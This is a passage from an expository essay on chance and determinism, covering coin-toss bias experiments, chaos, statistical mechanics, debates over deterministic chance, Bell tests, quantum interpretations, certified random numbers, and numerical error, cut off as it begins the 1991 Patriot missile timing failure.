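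The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model) of 50.6% to 50.9%. That is about 2,700 more tosses than an even split, or nine standard deviations. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.0%, with an interval of 49.8% to 50.2%. The two results are compatible because the coins started heads up about as often as tails up.

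The bias varied between people, from 48.7% for one tosser to 60.1% for another. Four people were above 53%, and without them the overall figure falls to 50.6%. Bartoš and colleagues estimate that the bias averaged 51.5% at the start and shrank with practice, perhaps disappearing after about 10,000 tosses. People may learn to toss with less wobble, but the experiment doesn't rule out fatigue or loss of attention as the cause.

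The tossers also knew the hypothesis, so some could have influenced the results, though a review of the videos found nothing suspicious. In an informal replication, 820 people tossed a coin ten times each, and the coin landed on its starting side in 50.87% of tosses. That is about 1.6 standard deviations above an even split, which is weak evidence by itself.

Someone who sees which side of a coin is up before the toss should therefore have a slightly different credence in heads from someone who doesn't. Bartoš told the University of Amsterdam, in *Heads or tails pure chance* (2023), that a person who knew the starting side and bet a dollar on each of 1,000 tosses would win $19 on average. That assumes the coin lands on its starting side nearly 51% of the time, and at 50.8% the gain would be about $15. The 50.8% is a physical fact about how people toss coins, and nobody knew it precisely before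 counting the results.

### Chaos

Keller's coin is hard to predict, but it isn't chaotic. A 1% error in measuring its upward speed produces a 1% error in the predicted number of turns, and a robot with accurate enough sensors could predict the result. In a **chaotic** system, small errors grow exponentially over time.

Gallow imagines a slot machine that stores a number between 0 and 1, called the seed. With each pull of the lever, the machine multiplies the latest number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps only the part after the decimal point. Gallow suggests 9,245.8698 and 6.282 as the constants. A pull pays out if the new number is between 0.222 and 0.223.

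Suppose a gambler knows the seed to within 10⁻¹⁵. Each pull multiplies her error by about 9,246, so after three pulls it is about 0.0008, almost as wide as the winning range. After four, it is larger than the whole interval from 0 to 1, and her prediction is worthless. To predict the 300th pull, she would need to know the seed to about 1,200 decimal places. But the seed and the rule fix every pull, so restarting the machine with the same seed would produce payouts on exactly the same pulls.

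In general, if errors grow by a factor of e^(λt) over a time t, and someone can measure the starting state to within d, her predictions will stay within a tolerance D until about

t = (1/λ) ln(D/d)

Making the measurement ten times more precise adds only 2.3/λ to this time, however good the measurement already was. In the baker's system, which doubles errors at each step, this gain is a little over three steps.

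Frequencies can remain predictable after individual results no longer are. About one seed in 1,000 leads to a payout on the 300th pull, and Gallow suggests checking this on a computer with 100,000 evenly spaced seeds, of which about 100 should win. An ordinary computer carries about 16 digits, so the path it calculates for each seed diverges from the true one within five pulls. The winners it lists are probably not the real ones, but the proportion is still right.

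If the world is undetermined at the scale of atoms, a chaotic system can also magnify a tiny undetermined disturbance until it changes a visible outcome. Lewis left open whether quantum chance affects coin tosses enough to give heads a chance of one half. Gallow thinks that Diaconis's coin-tossing machine shows it doesn't. That is true of the coin's flight, but the machine can't show whether quantum events affect the nerves and muscles of a person about to toss a coin.

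### Probabilities in statistical mechanics

Physicists apply similar reasoning to heat. Frigg and Hoefer (2010), in *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective*, give the example of a gas confined by a partition to the left half of a container. When the partition is removed, the gas spreads. Classical statistical mechanics gives this a probability very close to 1, yet it assumes that the molecules obey deterministic laws.

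The molecules could all stay on the left, but very few arrangements of their positions and velocities would keep them there. With only 100 molecules moving independently, the probability of finding them all on the left at a given later moment is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so the corresponding probability is far smaller. Physicists get these probabilities by treating every microscopic arrangement compatible with what they observe as equally likely, and this assumption needs an interpretation.

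The philosopher David Albert condensed the theory into three postulates: the universe obeys Newton's laws, it began in a state of low entropy (one that relatively few microscopic arrangements could produce), and every arrangement compatible with that beginning was equally likely. The low-entropy postulate is necessary because Newton's laws work equally well backward in time. Without it, the reasoning that predicts a half-melted ice cube will keep melting would also imply that the cube had probably formed by itself out of lukewarm water.

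Loewer argues that Albert's three postulates are a good candidate for Lewis's best system because they are short and yield the whole of statistical mechanics, along with probabilistic versions of the laws of thermodynamics. If he is right, the probabilities in them are chances in the same sense as those of radium decay, even though every molecule's path is determined. But Lewis himself said that chance can't be reconciled with determinism.

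### Schaffer's case against chance under determinism

Jonathan Schaffer gave the most developed argument for Lewis's answer in 2007. He held that a quantity counts as chance only if it does what chance is supposed to do, and that no probability strictly between 0 and 1 can do this in a deterministic world. Glynn's *Deterministic Chance* (2010) sets out Schaffer's reasoning and replies to it.

Part of Schaffer's argument is that an event with some chance of happening must be possible given the actual past and the actual laws. Suppose a coin in a deterministic world is about to land tails. The past and the laws together rule out heads, so heads can't have a chance of one half.

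According to Lewis, a reasonable person who knew the whole past and all the laws, and nothing else, should have a credence in heads equal to its chance. In a deterministic world, such a person could work out the result, so her credence, and therefore the chance, would be 0 or 1. Schaffer also argued that chances must follow from the past together with the laws of nature, and deterministic laws yield only chances of 0 and 1.

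Glynn replies that not all laws are fundamental. Suppose two pea plants each have one gene for round peas and one for wrinkled peas, as well as one for yellow peas and one for green. Round and yellow are dominant. Mendel's laws give their offspring a 3/16 chance of having round, green peas. These laws support predictions and explanations, and experiments have confirmed them, so Glynn counts them as genuine laws even if the laws governing atoms are deterministic.

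On this view, a chance is relative to a level of description. The chance is 3/16 at the level of genes and 0 or 1 at the level of atoms. Glynn argues that this is no more contradictory than a chance that changes with time, like the labyrinth walker's.

This allows Glynn to keep the Principal Principle. The complete state of the atoms contains more information about the peas than the 3/16 chance does, so it is inadmissible evidence relative to that chance. Someone who knows only the plants' genes should still have a credence of 3/16. Possibility can also be made relative to levels. Given only the parents' genes and Mendel's laws, green peas and yellow peas are both possible.

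Schaffer anticipated an appeal to higher-level laws and argued that they wouldn't be part of Lewis's best system. The fundamental laws plus an exact description of the universe's initial state would entail every event in history, so no system could be more informative. Hoefer replied that nobody knows how to measure the simplicity of such a description, which might count as one proposition or as infinitely many. Glynn adds that such a system would not state what generally happens when plants of a certain kind are crossed. That seems right if being informative includes stating general patterns, but the system would entail the result of every cross, and Schaffer could insist that this is enough.

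The larger problem with Glynn's proposal is that facts about the past no longer have to be admissible. The pea's 3/16 chance is a good guide only for people who don't know too much about the atoms. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, a radium atom's chance of decaying has no such limitation. This difference remains whether or not we call both probabilities chances. Lyon (2011), in *Deterministic probability*, argues that the probabilities of statistical mechanics and evolutionary theory are a third kind, distinct from both chances and anyone's credences.

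### Building chance from reasonable belief

Another group of philosophers starts from the method of arbitrary functions. The American statistician Leonard Savage noticed that people with very different opinions about a wheel's starting speed can have almost the same credence in black, as long as none of them is too sure of the speed. In the bell-curve example, one person might expect a coin to make about 19 turns and another about 15, but if each is unsure by a turn or so, both have a credence of almost exactly one half in heads.

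*Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (Myrvold, 2010) develops this into a concept of chance that is compatible with deterministic laws. An **epistemic chance** is the credence in an outcome that comes from applying the true physics to reasonable credences about the starting conditions. It depends partly on belief, but one person's odd opinion can't change it, and it also depends on how the coin or wheel behaves.

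Gallow raises a problem for Myrvold. Suppose a gambler receives strong but possibly misleading evidence that the next spin will land on black. She could then reasonably concentrate her credence on the speeds that lead to black. But her evidence does not affect the wheel, so the chance of black should stay at about one half.

Gallow therefore uses the credences that would be reasonable before any evidence about the starting conditions, together with the true physics. These credences only have to avoid distinguishing sharply between very similar possibilities, such as speeds of 400 and 400.5 degrees a second, and needn't be spread perfectly evenly. With a few further assumptions about rationality, he derives a version of the Principal Principle from this definition.

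The definition allows an event to have more than one chance. Suppose the casino chose the slot machine's seed by rolling a die to select one of six candidates, exactly one of which leads to a payout on the 300th pull. The equation that starts from the seed gives a payout a chance of about 1/1,000, while the one that starts from the roll of the die gives it a chance of 1/6. Someone who knows all this should have a credence of 1/6 in the payout. On Gallow's account, this is because her knowledge about the six candidates is evidence about the seed, which makes it inadmissible relative to the 1/1,000 chance. It isn't evidence about how the die will land, so the 1/6 chance can still guide her.

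Loewer objects to any account that explains physical events by what people believe. In an article about statistical mechanics, he asked what our ignorance of a gas could have to do with its behaviour. Gallow agrees that our ignorance has nothing to do with it. On his account, the physics of the coins explains why about half of them land heads, and the reasonable credences only show that this result was to be expected. A different weakness of his account is that it needs some credences to be unreasonable even for someone with no evidence, which de Finetti would deny.

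### Does the physics make the probabilities objective?

De Canson argues that the method of arbitrary functions can't turn a subjective probability into an objective one. The method is a mathematical theorem that takes a probability distribution over starting conditions as given. If this distribution describes how often a croupier spins at each speed, the theorem yields frequencies of black and red. It can also yield credences, if the distribution describes somebody's credences, so the interpretation comes from whoever applies the theorem.

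Many philosophers have been impressed that the result hardly depends on the starting distribution. De Canson calls this robustness, and denies that it is a kind of objectivity. The outcome of a chaotic system depends very sensitively on how it starts, but that doesn't make the outcome any less objective. Robustness also doesn't require motion. If an urn holds numbered balls that are either blue or white, the probability of drawing a white ball may hardly depend on the probabilities of the individual numbers. Grouping many numbers under two colours makes this probability robust, as the physics of a spinning wheel does for the wheel's outcomes.

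De Canson also criticises Myrvold's account, arguing that any authority an epistemic chance has over people's beliefs must come from an added rule about what to believe, which the physics can't supply. Two people who agree about the starting speeds should agree about the colours too, but only because it is a mistake to have different credences in the same event.

Myrvold and Gallow can accept most of this, because both add a standard of reasonable belief to the theorem rather than relying on the mathematics alone. Gallow says that chances, as he defines them, depend partly on what it is rational to believe and partly on physics. For example, if someone secretly puts a weight inside a die, nobody's credences about how people throw dice need change, but a larger share of the possible throws now ends in a 6. The chance of a 6 therefore rises even if the players don't know the die is loaded.

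De Canson could reply that the same is true of an urn if someone secretly repaints the balls, so motion isn't special here. That is correct, but the number of white balls in an urn is a physical fact too. De Canson also allows that physics can indirectly give us reasons for belief. If people's spins are smoothly spread, the wheel lands on black about half the time, and anyone who thinks credences should match known frequencies then has a reason to give black a credence of about one half.

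## Whether quantum outcomes are undetermined or merely unknown

A roulette player gives black a probability of one half because they don't know the exact speed of the wheel. If quantum probabilities also reflect ignorance, every radium atom has some undiscovered feature that determines when it will decay. Jaynes accused physicists of mistaking their ignorance of such causes for indeterminacy in nature. Experiments on pairs of particles now rule out a large class of hidden causes, but not all of them.

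### The Born rule

A silver atom behaves like a tiny magnet because of a property called **spin**. If a physicist sends one through a suitable magnetic field, the field deflects it either up or down by a fixed amount, and never by anything in between. Suppose she keeps only the atoms that went up and sends them through a second field. If the second field points the same way as the first, they all go up again. If she tilts it by an angle θ, some go up along the tilted axis and the rest go down. The probability that an atom goes up is

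cos²(θ/2)

which is 75% for a tilt of 60 degrees, 50% for 90 degrees and 0 for 180 degrees.

This formula is a case of the **Born rule**, which Max Born proposed in 1926. An atom's **quantum state**, or wavefunction, assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result, and the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude's size. In the example, the amplitude for up is cos(θ/2) and the amplitude for down is sin(θ/2). The state changes smoothly and deterministically between measurements, according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in the same year, and probability is involved only when somebody measures it.

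### Superposition is not ignorance of up or down

An atom is in a **superposition** of up and down when both have an amplitude other than zero. Suppose a physicist has a batch of atoms in the state

(1/√2) up + (1/√2) down

The Born rule gives each atom a probability of one half of going up. A colleague prepares a second batch by tossing a coin for each atom to decide whether to make it definitely up or definitely down, then hides the results. About half of these atoms will go up too, so no one can tell the batches apart by measuring them vertically.

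A horizontal measurement can distinguish the two batches. Every atom in the first batch goes right, while about half of those in the second go right and half go left. This happens because amplitudes can be negative. An "up" atom has an amplitude of 1/√2 for both right and left, while a "down" atom has 1/√2 for right and −1/√2 for left. In a superposition, the amplitudes add before they are squared, so the amplitude for right is ½ + ½ = 1 and the amplitude for left is ½ − ½ = 0. In the second batch, each atom is either up or down, so the probabilities add instead, and the probability of right is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. If ten atoms in a row go right, the coin-tossing colleague is a poor explanation, because ten atoms from the second batch would all go right only once in 1,024 tries on average.

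So an equal superposition doesn't express ignorance about whether an atom is up or down, but it could still express ignorance about something else. Suppose each atom carries a hidden number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. When measured along an axis at angle θ from its prepared direction, the atom goes up exactly when its number is less than cos²(θ/2). This deterministic model gives the right probability for every measurement on a single atom, including the certain result along the horizontal axis. Anyone who knew the hidden number could predict the result.

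Some physicists think the quantum state describes knowledge rather than reality. In 2011 Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph derived a theorem against this view for a broad class of theories that assume an underlying reality. Leifer (2014), in *Is the Quantum State Real?*, considers it the strongest of three such arguments but "not bulletproof", because it needs extra assumptions. Even if the state is real, hidden facts might exist alongside it. Physicists need more than one particle to test for them.

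### Bell's argument

Two particles are **entangled** when they share a quantum state that can't be separated into a state for each. In one such state, two experimenters who measure spin along the same axis always get opposite results, however far apart they are. This correlation can have an ordinary explanation. If somebody posts the two gloves of a pair in separate boxes, the recipients will always find opposite hands, because each glove was left or right before it was posted. Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics must be incomplete, because it leaves out whatever fixes the particles' results in advance.

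In 1964 the physicist John Bell found that such an explanation fails once Alice and Bob use different axes. The usual version of his argument, by John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, is called CHSH after their initials. For each pair of particles, Alice chooses one of two measurements for hers and Bob chooses one of two for his. Each result is +1 or −1.

Suppose the particles left their source with all four results already fixed: a₀ and a₁ for Alice's two measurements, b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. Suppose also that neither person's choice affects the other's result. Then for every pair

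a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁)

If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is zero and the second is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't exceed 2.

Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products for each pair. But if their choices have nothing to do with the fixed values, the pairs on which they measure a₀b₀ are a fair sample of all the pairs, and so are the others. The four measured averages therefore obey the same limit:

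S = ⟨a₀b₀⟩ + ⟨a₀b₁⟩ + ⟨a₁b₀⟩ − ⟨a₁b₁⟩ ≤ 2

Quantum mechanics predicts that the average product of the two results is minus the cosine of the angle between the axes. If Alice's axes are at 0 and 90 degrees and Bob's are at 225 and 135 degrees, three of the four combinations are 135 degrees apart, with an average product of 0.707. The fourth, in which both use their second axis, is 45 degrees apart, with an average of −0.707. S subtracts the fourth average, so it equals 4 × 0.707, or 2.83.

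The difference is easier to picture as a game. Alice and Bob win a round if their results match, unless both choose their second measurement, in which case they win if their results differ. If all four combinations of measurements are equally common, they win with probability ½ + S/8. With fixed values they can win at most 75% of rounds, but with entangled particles they can win about 85%.

The argument doesn't show that the results must be undetermined. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, stress that it doesn't assume determinism. Suppose the source fixes only a probability for each result, and the two particles then settle their results separately by chance. For each pair, Alice's average result for each measurement lies between −1 and 1, and so does Bob's. The same expression, calculated from these averages, is greatest when every average is 1 or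 −1, so S still can't exceed 2. A value above 2 therefore conflicts with separate chances as well as with separate fixed values.

A higher value rules out the combination of two assumptions. **Locality** is the assumption that the result on each side depends only on the local measurement and on causes the particles share from their common past. **Freedom of choice** is the assumption that Alice's and Bob's settings are independent of those causes. The argument also assumes that each measurement has a single result. At least one of these three assumptions must be false in any theory that agrees with the experiments, whether or not the theory is deterministic.

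### The experiments

Early tests found S above 2 but left loopholes. In the locality loophole, Alice's and Bob's devices are close enough for a signal to pass between them during a trial, so one device's result could in principle depend on the other's setting. In the detection loophole, the detectors miss many particles, and those they catch may not be a fair sample.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, were the first to close both loopholes at once. They entangled electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart at Delft University of Technology. Each laboratory chose a measurement at random and completed it within 4.27 millionths of a second, the time light takes to cross that distance. A detector in a third laboratory, between the two, signalled when the electrons were entangled, which happened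 only about once an hour. The team could therefore count every trial that followed a signal. In 245 trials over 220 hours, S was 2.42, with a standard deviation of 0.20.

An analysis that allowed the devices to remember earlier trials gave a probability of 0.039 that a local theory would produce a violation at least that large. That is weak evidence for a claim of this importance. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016) describes a second run of 300 trials, for which the same kind of analysis gave a probability of 0.061.

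Later experiments all but ruled out luck as an explanation. Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, linked two superconducting circuits through a 30-metre waveguide cooled to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero. In more than a million trials they found an S of 2.0747, with a standard deviation of 0.0033. The probability that a local theory would produce a result at least this extreme was below 1 in 10¹⁰⁸. The violation was smaller than in Delft, but the evidence was far stronger because there were thousands of times as many trials. S fell short of 2.83 mainly because the entanglement was imperfect. Given the quality of entanglement and readout the team measured, S could not have been much above 2.09.

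Freedom of choice is harder to test. Experimenters normally use random number generators to choose the settings, and some common cause might influence both the generators and the particles. *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) describes the Big Bell Test of 30 November 2016, in which about 100,000 volunteers around the world made the choices instead. But a common cause could influence human choices too. *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* (2026) adds that every loophole-free test requires trusting some devices, such as the clocks and rulers that show the two sides were too far apart to communicate.

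### Certified random numbers

A Bell test can also certify that nobody could have predicted all its results. Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, knew before each trial what both devices would show for every combination of settings. If neither person's result ever depended on the other's setting, each trial would have four fixed values, and S couldn't exceed 2. So if S is above 2, one person's result must sometimes depend on the other's setting. If it is Alice's, Eve could stand next to her, see her result, and sometimes work out which setting Bob had just chosen before light could travel from him to Alice. So if faster-than-light signals are impossible and the settings are independent of the devices, Eve can't predict every result. The further S is above 2, the less she can predict.

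*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2025) describes a public source of random numbers in Boulder, Colorado, that uses this reasoning. For each request, the team runs 15 million trials in about a minute on pairs of entangled photons, measuring them at stations 110 metres apart. The raw results are far from evenly random, so one program checks that the best possible guess at the whole record would succeed with a probability of at most about 1 in 2⁸²⁰, and a second then condenses the record into 512 bits. In the first 40 days, the procedure succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

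Kavuri and colleagues certify that the 512 bits are very nearly uniform, meaning that every string of 512 bits is about equally likely, even for someone who knows the settings and has other ordinary information about the devices. The permitted error is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion, which strictly limits the departure from uniformity multiplied by the probability that the procedure succeeds. They assume that in the Bell test nothing can signal faster than light, the settings are independent of the devices, the distance and time measurements are accurate, and the recording equipment works faithfully and is secure. The program that condenses the record also needs a random seed from an independent source. They need no assumptions about how the photon source or the measuring devices work inside.

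Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental randomness amplification*, note that unpredictability, like chance, is a property of a process, not of a list of digits. They also weaken the assumption that the settings are perfectly random, which is a strong one for an experiment meant to produce random numbers. They allow the settings to come from a source whose next bit an adversary could guess with a probability of up to 50.75%. No classical method can turn the bits from such a source into perfectly random ones.

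Kulikov and colleagues ran 1,342,177,280 trials in about nine hours on an improved version of the 30-metre apparatus and found an average S of 2.271. From about 5.4 billion imperfect bits they produced 45,025,658 bits that are perfectly random, except for a 1 in 10¹² probability that the procedure failed. This guarantee holds only if the source of the imperfect bits was as good as they assumed. Tests of the source were consistent with that assumption, but no test can measure how much an adversary might know. If the settings were entirely predictable, a Bell test could not certify any randomness.

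Both certificates show that nobody with the assumed powers could have predicted the bits, but something that no one can discover might still have fixed them.

### Theories that agree on the probabilities

In the textbook view, known as the **Copenhagen interpretation**, a particle has no definite spin along an axis until somebody measures it. The outcome is undetermined beforehand, and the measurement produces one result with the probability given by the Born rule. Critics object that this leaves unclear what counts as a measurement, and why an atom's interaction with a magnet should follow Schrödinger's equation while its interaction with a laboratory does not.

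**Collapse theories** change the Schrödinger equation. In the best-known version, from 1986, each particle jumps at random to a well-defined position, on average about once in several hundred million years. A pointer in an instrument has perhaps 10²³ particles, so about ten million jumps happen in it every second. Because the particles are entangled, a single jump settles where the whole pointer is. The chances are part of the basic law, so if a theory like this is true, quantum outcomes are undetermined. Experiments can in principle distinguish the changed equation from the usual one, but they haven't found any deviation so far.

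In **Bohmian mechanics**, the deterministic theory that David Bohm published in 1952, the wavefunction guides particles that always have definite positions. An atom in the equal superposition of spin up and spin down leaves the measuring magnet upwards if it starts in the upper half of the wave. If the physicist swaps the magnet's poles, the same atom still leaves upwards, but she now records it as spin down. The atom's starting position and the arrangement of the magnet together determine what she records, so the measurement doesn't reveal a spin that the atom already had.

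The Born rule's probabilities then describe ignorance of the starting positions, much as a gambler's probabilities describe ignorance of a wheel's speed. A gambler could measure the wheel's speed more accurately, but if the positions are spread in the way the Born rule requires, Bohmian mechanics implies that nobody can ever learn them accurately enough to predict better than the rule does. The theory violates locality because the guiding wave links distant particles, so Alice's choice of setting can instantly affect Bob's particle. She can't use this to send a message, since neither of them knows the positions. But an instantaneous effect needs a single universal time, which is hard to reconcile with special relativity.

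Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reports that in 2025 a team that measured the speed of particles tunnelling through barriers argued that the results conflicted with Bohmian mechanics. It is hard to see how the results could refute the theory. Bohmian mechanics gives the same probabilities as standard quantum mechanics for the readings of any instrument, so a reading that standard theory can explain is no evidence against Bohmian mechanics.

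Hugh Everett's 1957 theory, now known as the **many-worlds interpretation**, is deterministic in another way. Schrödinger's equation always holds, the wavefunction never collapses, and a measurement splits the world into branches, so that each possible result occurs in some branch. Bell's argument doesn't apply, because it assumes that each measurement has one result.

But it is not obvious what a probability could mean if every outcome happens. When the physicist tilts her magnet by 60 degrees, the atom will go up in some branches and down in others, and she may know this and everything else about the state. Yet the Born rule assigns a probability of 75% to up, whereas counting the two results would suggest 50%. David Deutsch and David Wallace reply that a rational person who expects to branch would weight the branches by their squared amplitudes when deciding how to bet. Another reply is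 that after the measurement, but before she looks, she doesn't know which branch she is in, so she has a credence about it, as a bystander does about a covered coin. Both replies have to justify the weights of 75% and 25%, and critics doubt that they do so without assuming the Born rule.

**Superdeterminism** keeps locality and single results but gives up freedom of choice. On this view, something in the shared past of the particles and the experimenters ties the settings to the hidden values. The pairs on which Alice measures a₀ are then not a fair sample, so S can exceed 2. No experiment can exclude this, since any method of choosing the settings might also depend on that shared past. But a small correlation isn't enough. Del Santo and Gisin note that physicists can still derive suitable Bell inequalities when the settings are only very slightly independent of the hidden values.

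The usual objection to superdeterminism, as *Certifying closed labs in device-independent tests of indefinite causality* explains, is that it would undermine scientific inference in general. A drug trial works only if the method that assigns patients to the drug is independent of how ill they are. If the choices of 100,000 volunteers could be correlated with the properties of a few photons, the assignment of patients could be correlated with their illness too. A superdeterminist can answer that only entangled particles behave like this, but then has to explain why. I find the objection a convincing reason not to believe superdeterminism, though it doesn't refute it.

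Finally, **quantum Bayesianism**, or QBism, extends de Finetti's view to quantum mechanics. Caves, Fuchs and Schack, in *Subjective probability and quantum certainty*, argue that every quantum probability and every quantum state is somebody's credence. Even when the Born rule gives a probability of 1, the certainty belongs to the person, and nothing in the atom guarantees the result. But the Born rule itself is not a matter of opinion. They compare it to the rules of probability, since it governs how a person's credences about different measurements should fit together. For example, someone who is certain that an atom would go up along the vertical axis should have a credence of 75% that it would go up along an axis tilted by 60 degrees.

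QBists such as Caves and colleagues deny that measurements have preassigned outcomes. Their view shows that someone can treat all probabilities as credences and still hold that the world is undetermined. But it has difficulty explaining why anyone should follow the Born rule. A person who obeyed the axioms of probability but ignored the Born rule would still be coherent, meaning that no bookmaker could guarantee her a loss, so the reason to follow the rule must be some fact about the world. QBists need to say what that fact is without calling it a chance.

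### Could a better theory predict more?

Even if no theory can predict quantum results with certainty, some undiscovered fact might allow somewhat better predictions than quantum theory does. Colbeck and Renner (2012), in *The completeness of quantum theory for predicting measurement outcomes*, imagine a theory that adds a parameter to the quantum state. Knowing the parameter might, for instance, let someone guess a 50/50 result correctly three-quarters of the time. Anyone who didn't know it would get the usual quantum probabilities, so the statistics collected so far are compatible with its existence.

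*No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (Colbeck and Renner, 2010; journal version 2011) proves that no additional parameter can improve quantum theory's predictions, assuming that quantum mechanics is correct in its statistics and its description of the measuring process, and that experimenters can choose their settings freely.

Their proof uses a longer version of Bell's argument. Alice and Bob each choose among N axes, and the 2N axes together are evenly spaced over half a turn. The axes are numbered in order from 0 to 2N − 1, with even numbers for Alice and odd numbers for Bob. Bob swaps the labels of his two outcomes so that results along the same axis would always agree. Results on neighbouring axes then nearly always agree, while results on the first and last axes, which point in nearly opposite directions, nearly always disagree.

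If the extra parameter fixes all the results in advance for some pairs, then along the fan the fixed value either changes at some step, so that two neighbours disagree, or never changes, so that the first and last agree. Each of these pairs therefore breaks at least one of the 2N expectations. But in quantum mechanics each expectation has a probability of only sin²(π/4N) of failing, and the 2N probabilities add up to about π²/8N. With 100 axes each, the total is 0.012, so the parameter can fix the results of at most 1.2% of pairs. Adding more axes brings this limit arbitrarily close to zero. Colbeck and Renner show that the limit also applies to a parameter that only shifts the probabilities, and they extend the conclusion from entangled pairs to measurements on any system whose quantum state is fully specified.

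Colbeck and Renner conclude that the universe is "not deterministic" and that quantum theory sets the limit on how well anyone can predict it. Their theorem doesn't establish that the universe is not deterministic, because it relies on a strong assumption of free choice. The assumption requires that a setting can be independent of everything outside its future light cone (the region that a signal from the choice could reach at or below the speed of light), including Bob's distant result and any hidden fact on his side. In Bohmian mechanics, Alice's choice can influence Bob's particle immediately, so the assumption fails even though nothing constrains what she chooses. Colbeck and Renner acknowledge that Bohmian mechanics violates it, and that someone who believed in a universal time might prefer a weaker definition of freedom.

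*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) contains the related criticism that Colbeck and Renner don't make clear whether the extra information has to be accessible to anyone. If it does, Bohmians can agree with the conclusion, since nobody can use the hidden positions to improve a forecast. If it doesn't, the theorem depends on an assumption that Bohmians have always rejected, that a result on one side can't depend on the distant setting once the complete state of the pair is given. The proof is a strong reason to think that nobody will ever forecast the decay of a radium atom better than quantum mechanics does, but it leaves open whether the decay has a hidden cause.

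### What physicists believe

Nature emailed more than 15,000 researchers in 2025 to ask which interpretation of quantum mechanics they preferred, and Gibney reports the answers of 1,101 respondents. Of these, 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, 17% chose approaches that treat the quantum state as information, 15% chose many worlds, 7% chose Bohmian mechanics, 4% chose collapse theories, and at most about 1% chose superdeterminism. Among all respondents, 24% thought their preferred interpretation was correct, while the others regarded it as adequate or merely useful. Among those who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum mechanics, 20% chose Copenhagen.

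Most of the people Nature contacted didn't reply, and those who did may care more about the subject than their colleagues, so the percentages only roughly indicate what physicists think. They are not evidence of which theory is true. They show that a physicist can use the Born rule every day without deciding whether its probabilities are chances. About 58% of respondents expected experiments to help choose between the interpretations. This is most realistic for collapse theories, which predict small deviations from Schrödinger's equation that a sensitive enough experiment could find or exclude.

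## Approximation error and why it is not randomness

Physicists use the same decay law whether or not some hidden fact decides when each atom decays, and their calculations have errors of their own. If a physicist has 100 atoms with a half-life of one hour, she should expect 50 to be left after an hour. The actual number varies from one sample to the next because each atom survives or decays by chance. The standard deviation is √(100 × ½ × ½), or 5, and about 96% of such samples would have between 40 and 60 atoms left.

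The expected number N changes over time according to the equation

dN/dt = −0.693 N

where t is in hours and 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This equation has an exact solution, but many equations in science don't, and computers usually solve those by stepping forward in time. At the start of each step, the program works out how fast N is falling and assumes that the speed stays the same until the end of the step. If she solves the decay equation this way in a single step of one hour, the program subtracts 69.3 from 100 and gets 30.7. That is far too low, because the decays should slow down as the atoms run out. Ten steps of six minutes give 100 × (1 − 0.0693)¹⁰, or 48.8. A hundred steps give 49.9.

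Each tenfold increase in the number of steps cuts the error to about a tenth, so she can make it as small as she likes. More steps do not change the standard deviation of 5, which comes from the atoms. Even if she calculates the expected number exactly, the next sample may have 44 atoms left. The program, however, gives 48.8 every time she runs it with ten steps.

With 100 atoms she would hardly notice an error of 1.2, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. With a million atoms, the standard deviation is 500 around an expected count of 500,000, while the ten-step program's answer is about 12,400 too low, or 25 standard deviations. The program's error is 2.5% of the expected count whatever the size of the sample.

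### Where errors come from

The error in the stepped calculation is a **truncation error**, which arises when a program replaces a continuous or endless process with a finite number of steps. A **rounding error** arises because a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Both are numerical errors, meaning the program solves the equation imperfectly. Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, separates them from missing or mistaken physics and from wrong input values, which also lead to bad predictions.

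The example would leave out relevant physics if the sample also contained a parent isotope whose decay kept adding new atoms. An input would be wrong if the physicist took the half-life to be 61 minutes, which would make the exact solution 50.6.

These errors can hide one another. Suppose she doesn't know the half-life, and adjusts it until the ten-step program agrees with counts from a very large sample. She will settle on 62.1 minutes, because a half-life that is too long compensates for steps that are too coarse. Her program now fits the data, but the half-life is wrong, and anyone who uses it in a better program will get 51.2 atoms after an hour. Smyl cites Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's warning that fitting a flawed model to data can badly mislead people about physical quantities.

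Simulations that use random numbers also have a **sampling error**. The physicist could have a program draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each atom and remove the atom if the number is below one half. One run might leave 47 atoms and the next 53, just as real samples vary. If she averages 10,000 runs, the average will have a standard deviation of 0.05. More runs will reduce that further, but they won't reduce the standard deviation of 5 between individual runs, which the simulation is supposed to reproduce. They also won't correct a truncation error. If the program takes ten steps and gives each surviving atom a 6.93% probability of decaying in each one (the correct figure is 6.70%), the average will approach 48.8 instead of 50.

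### A clock that was always slow

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, traced the failure to how the system's computer calculated time.

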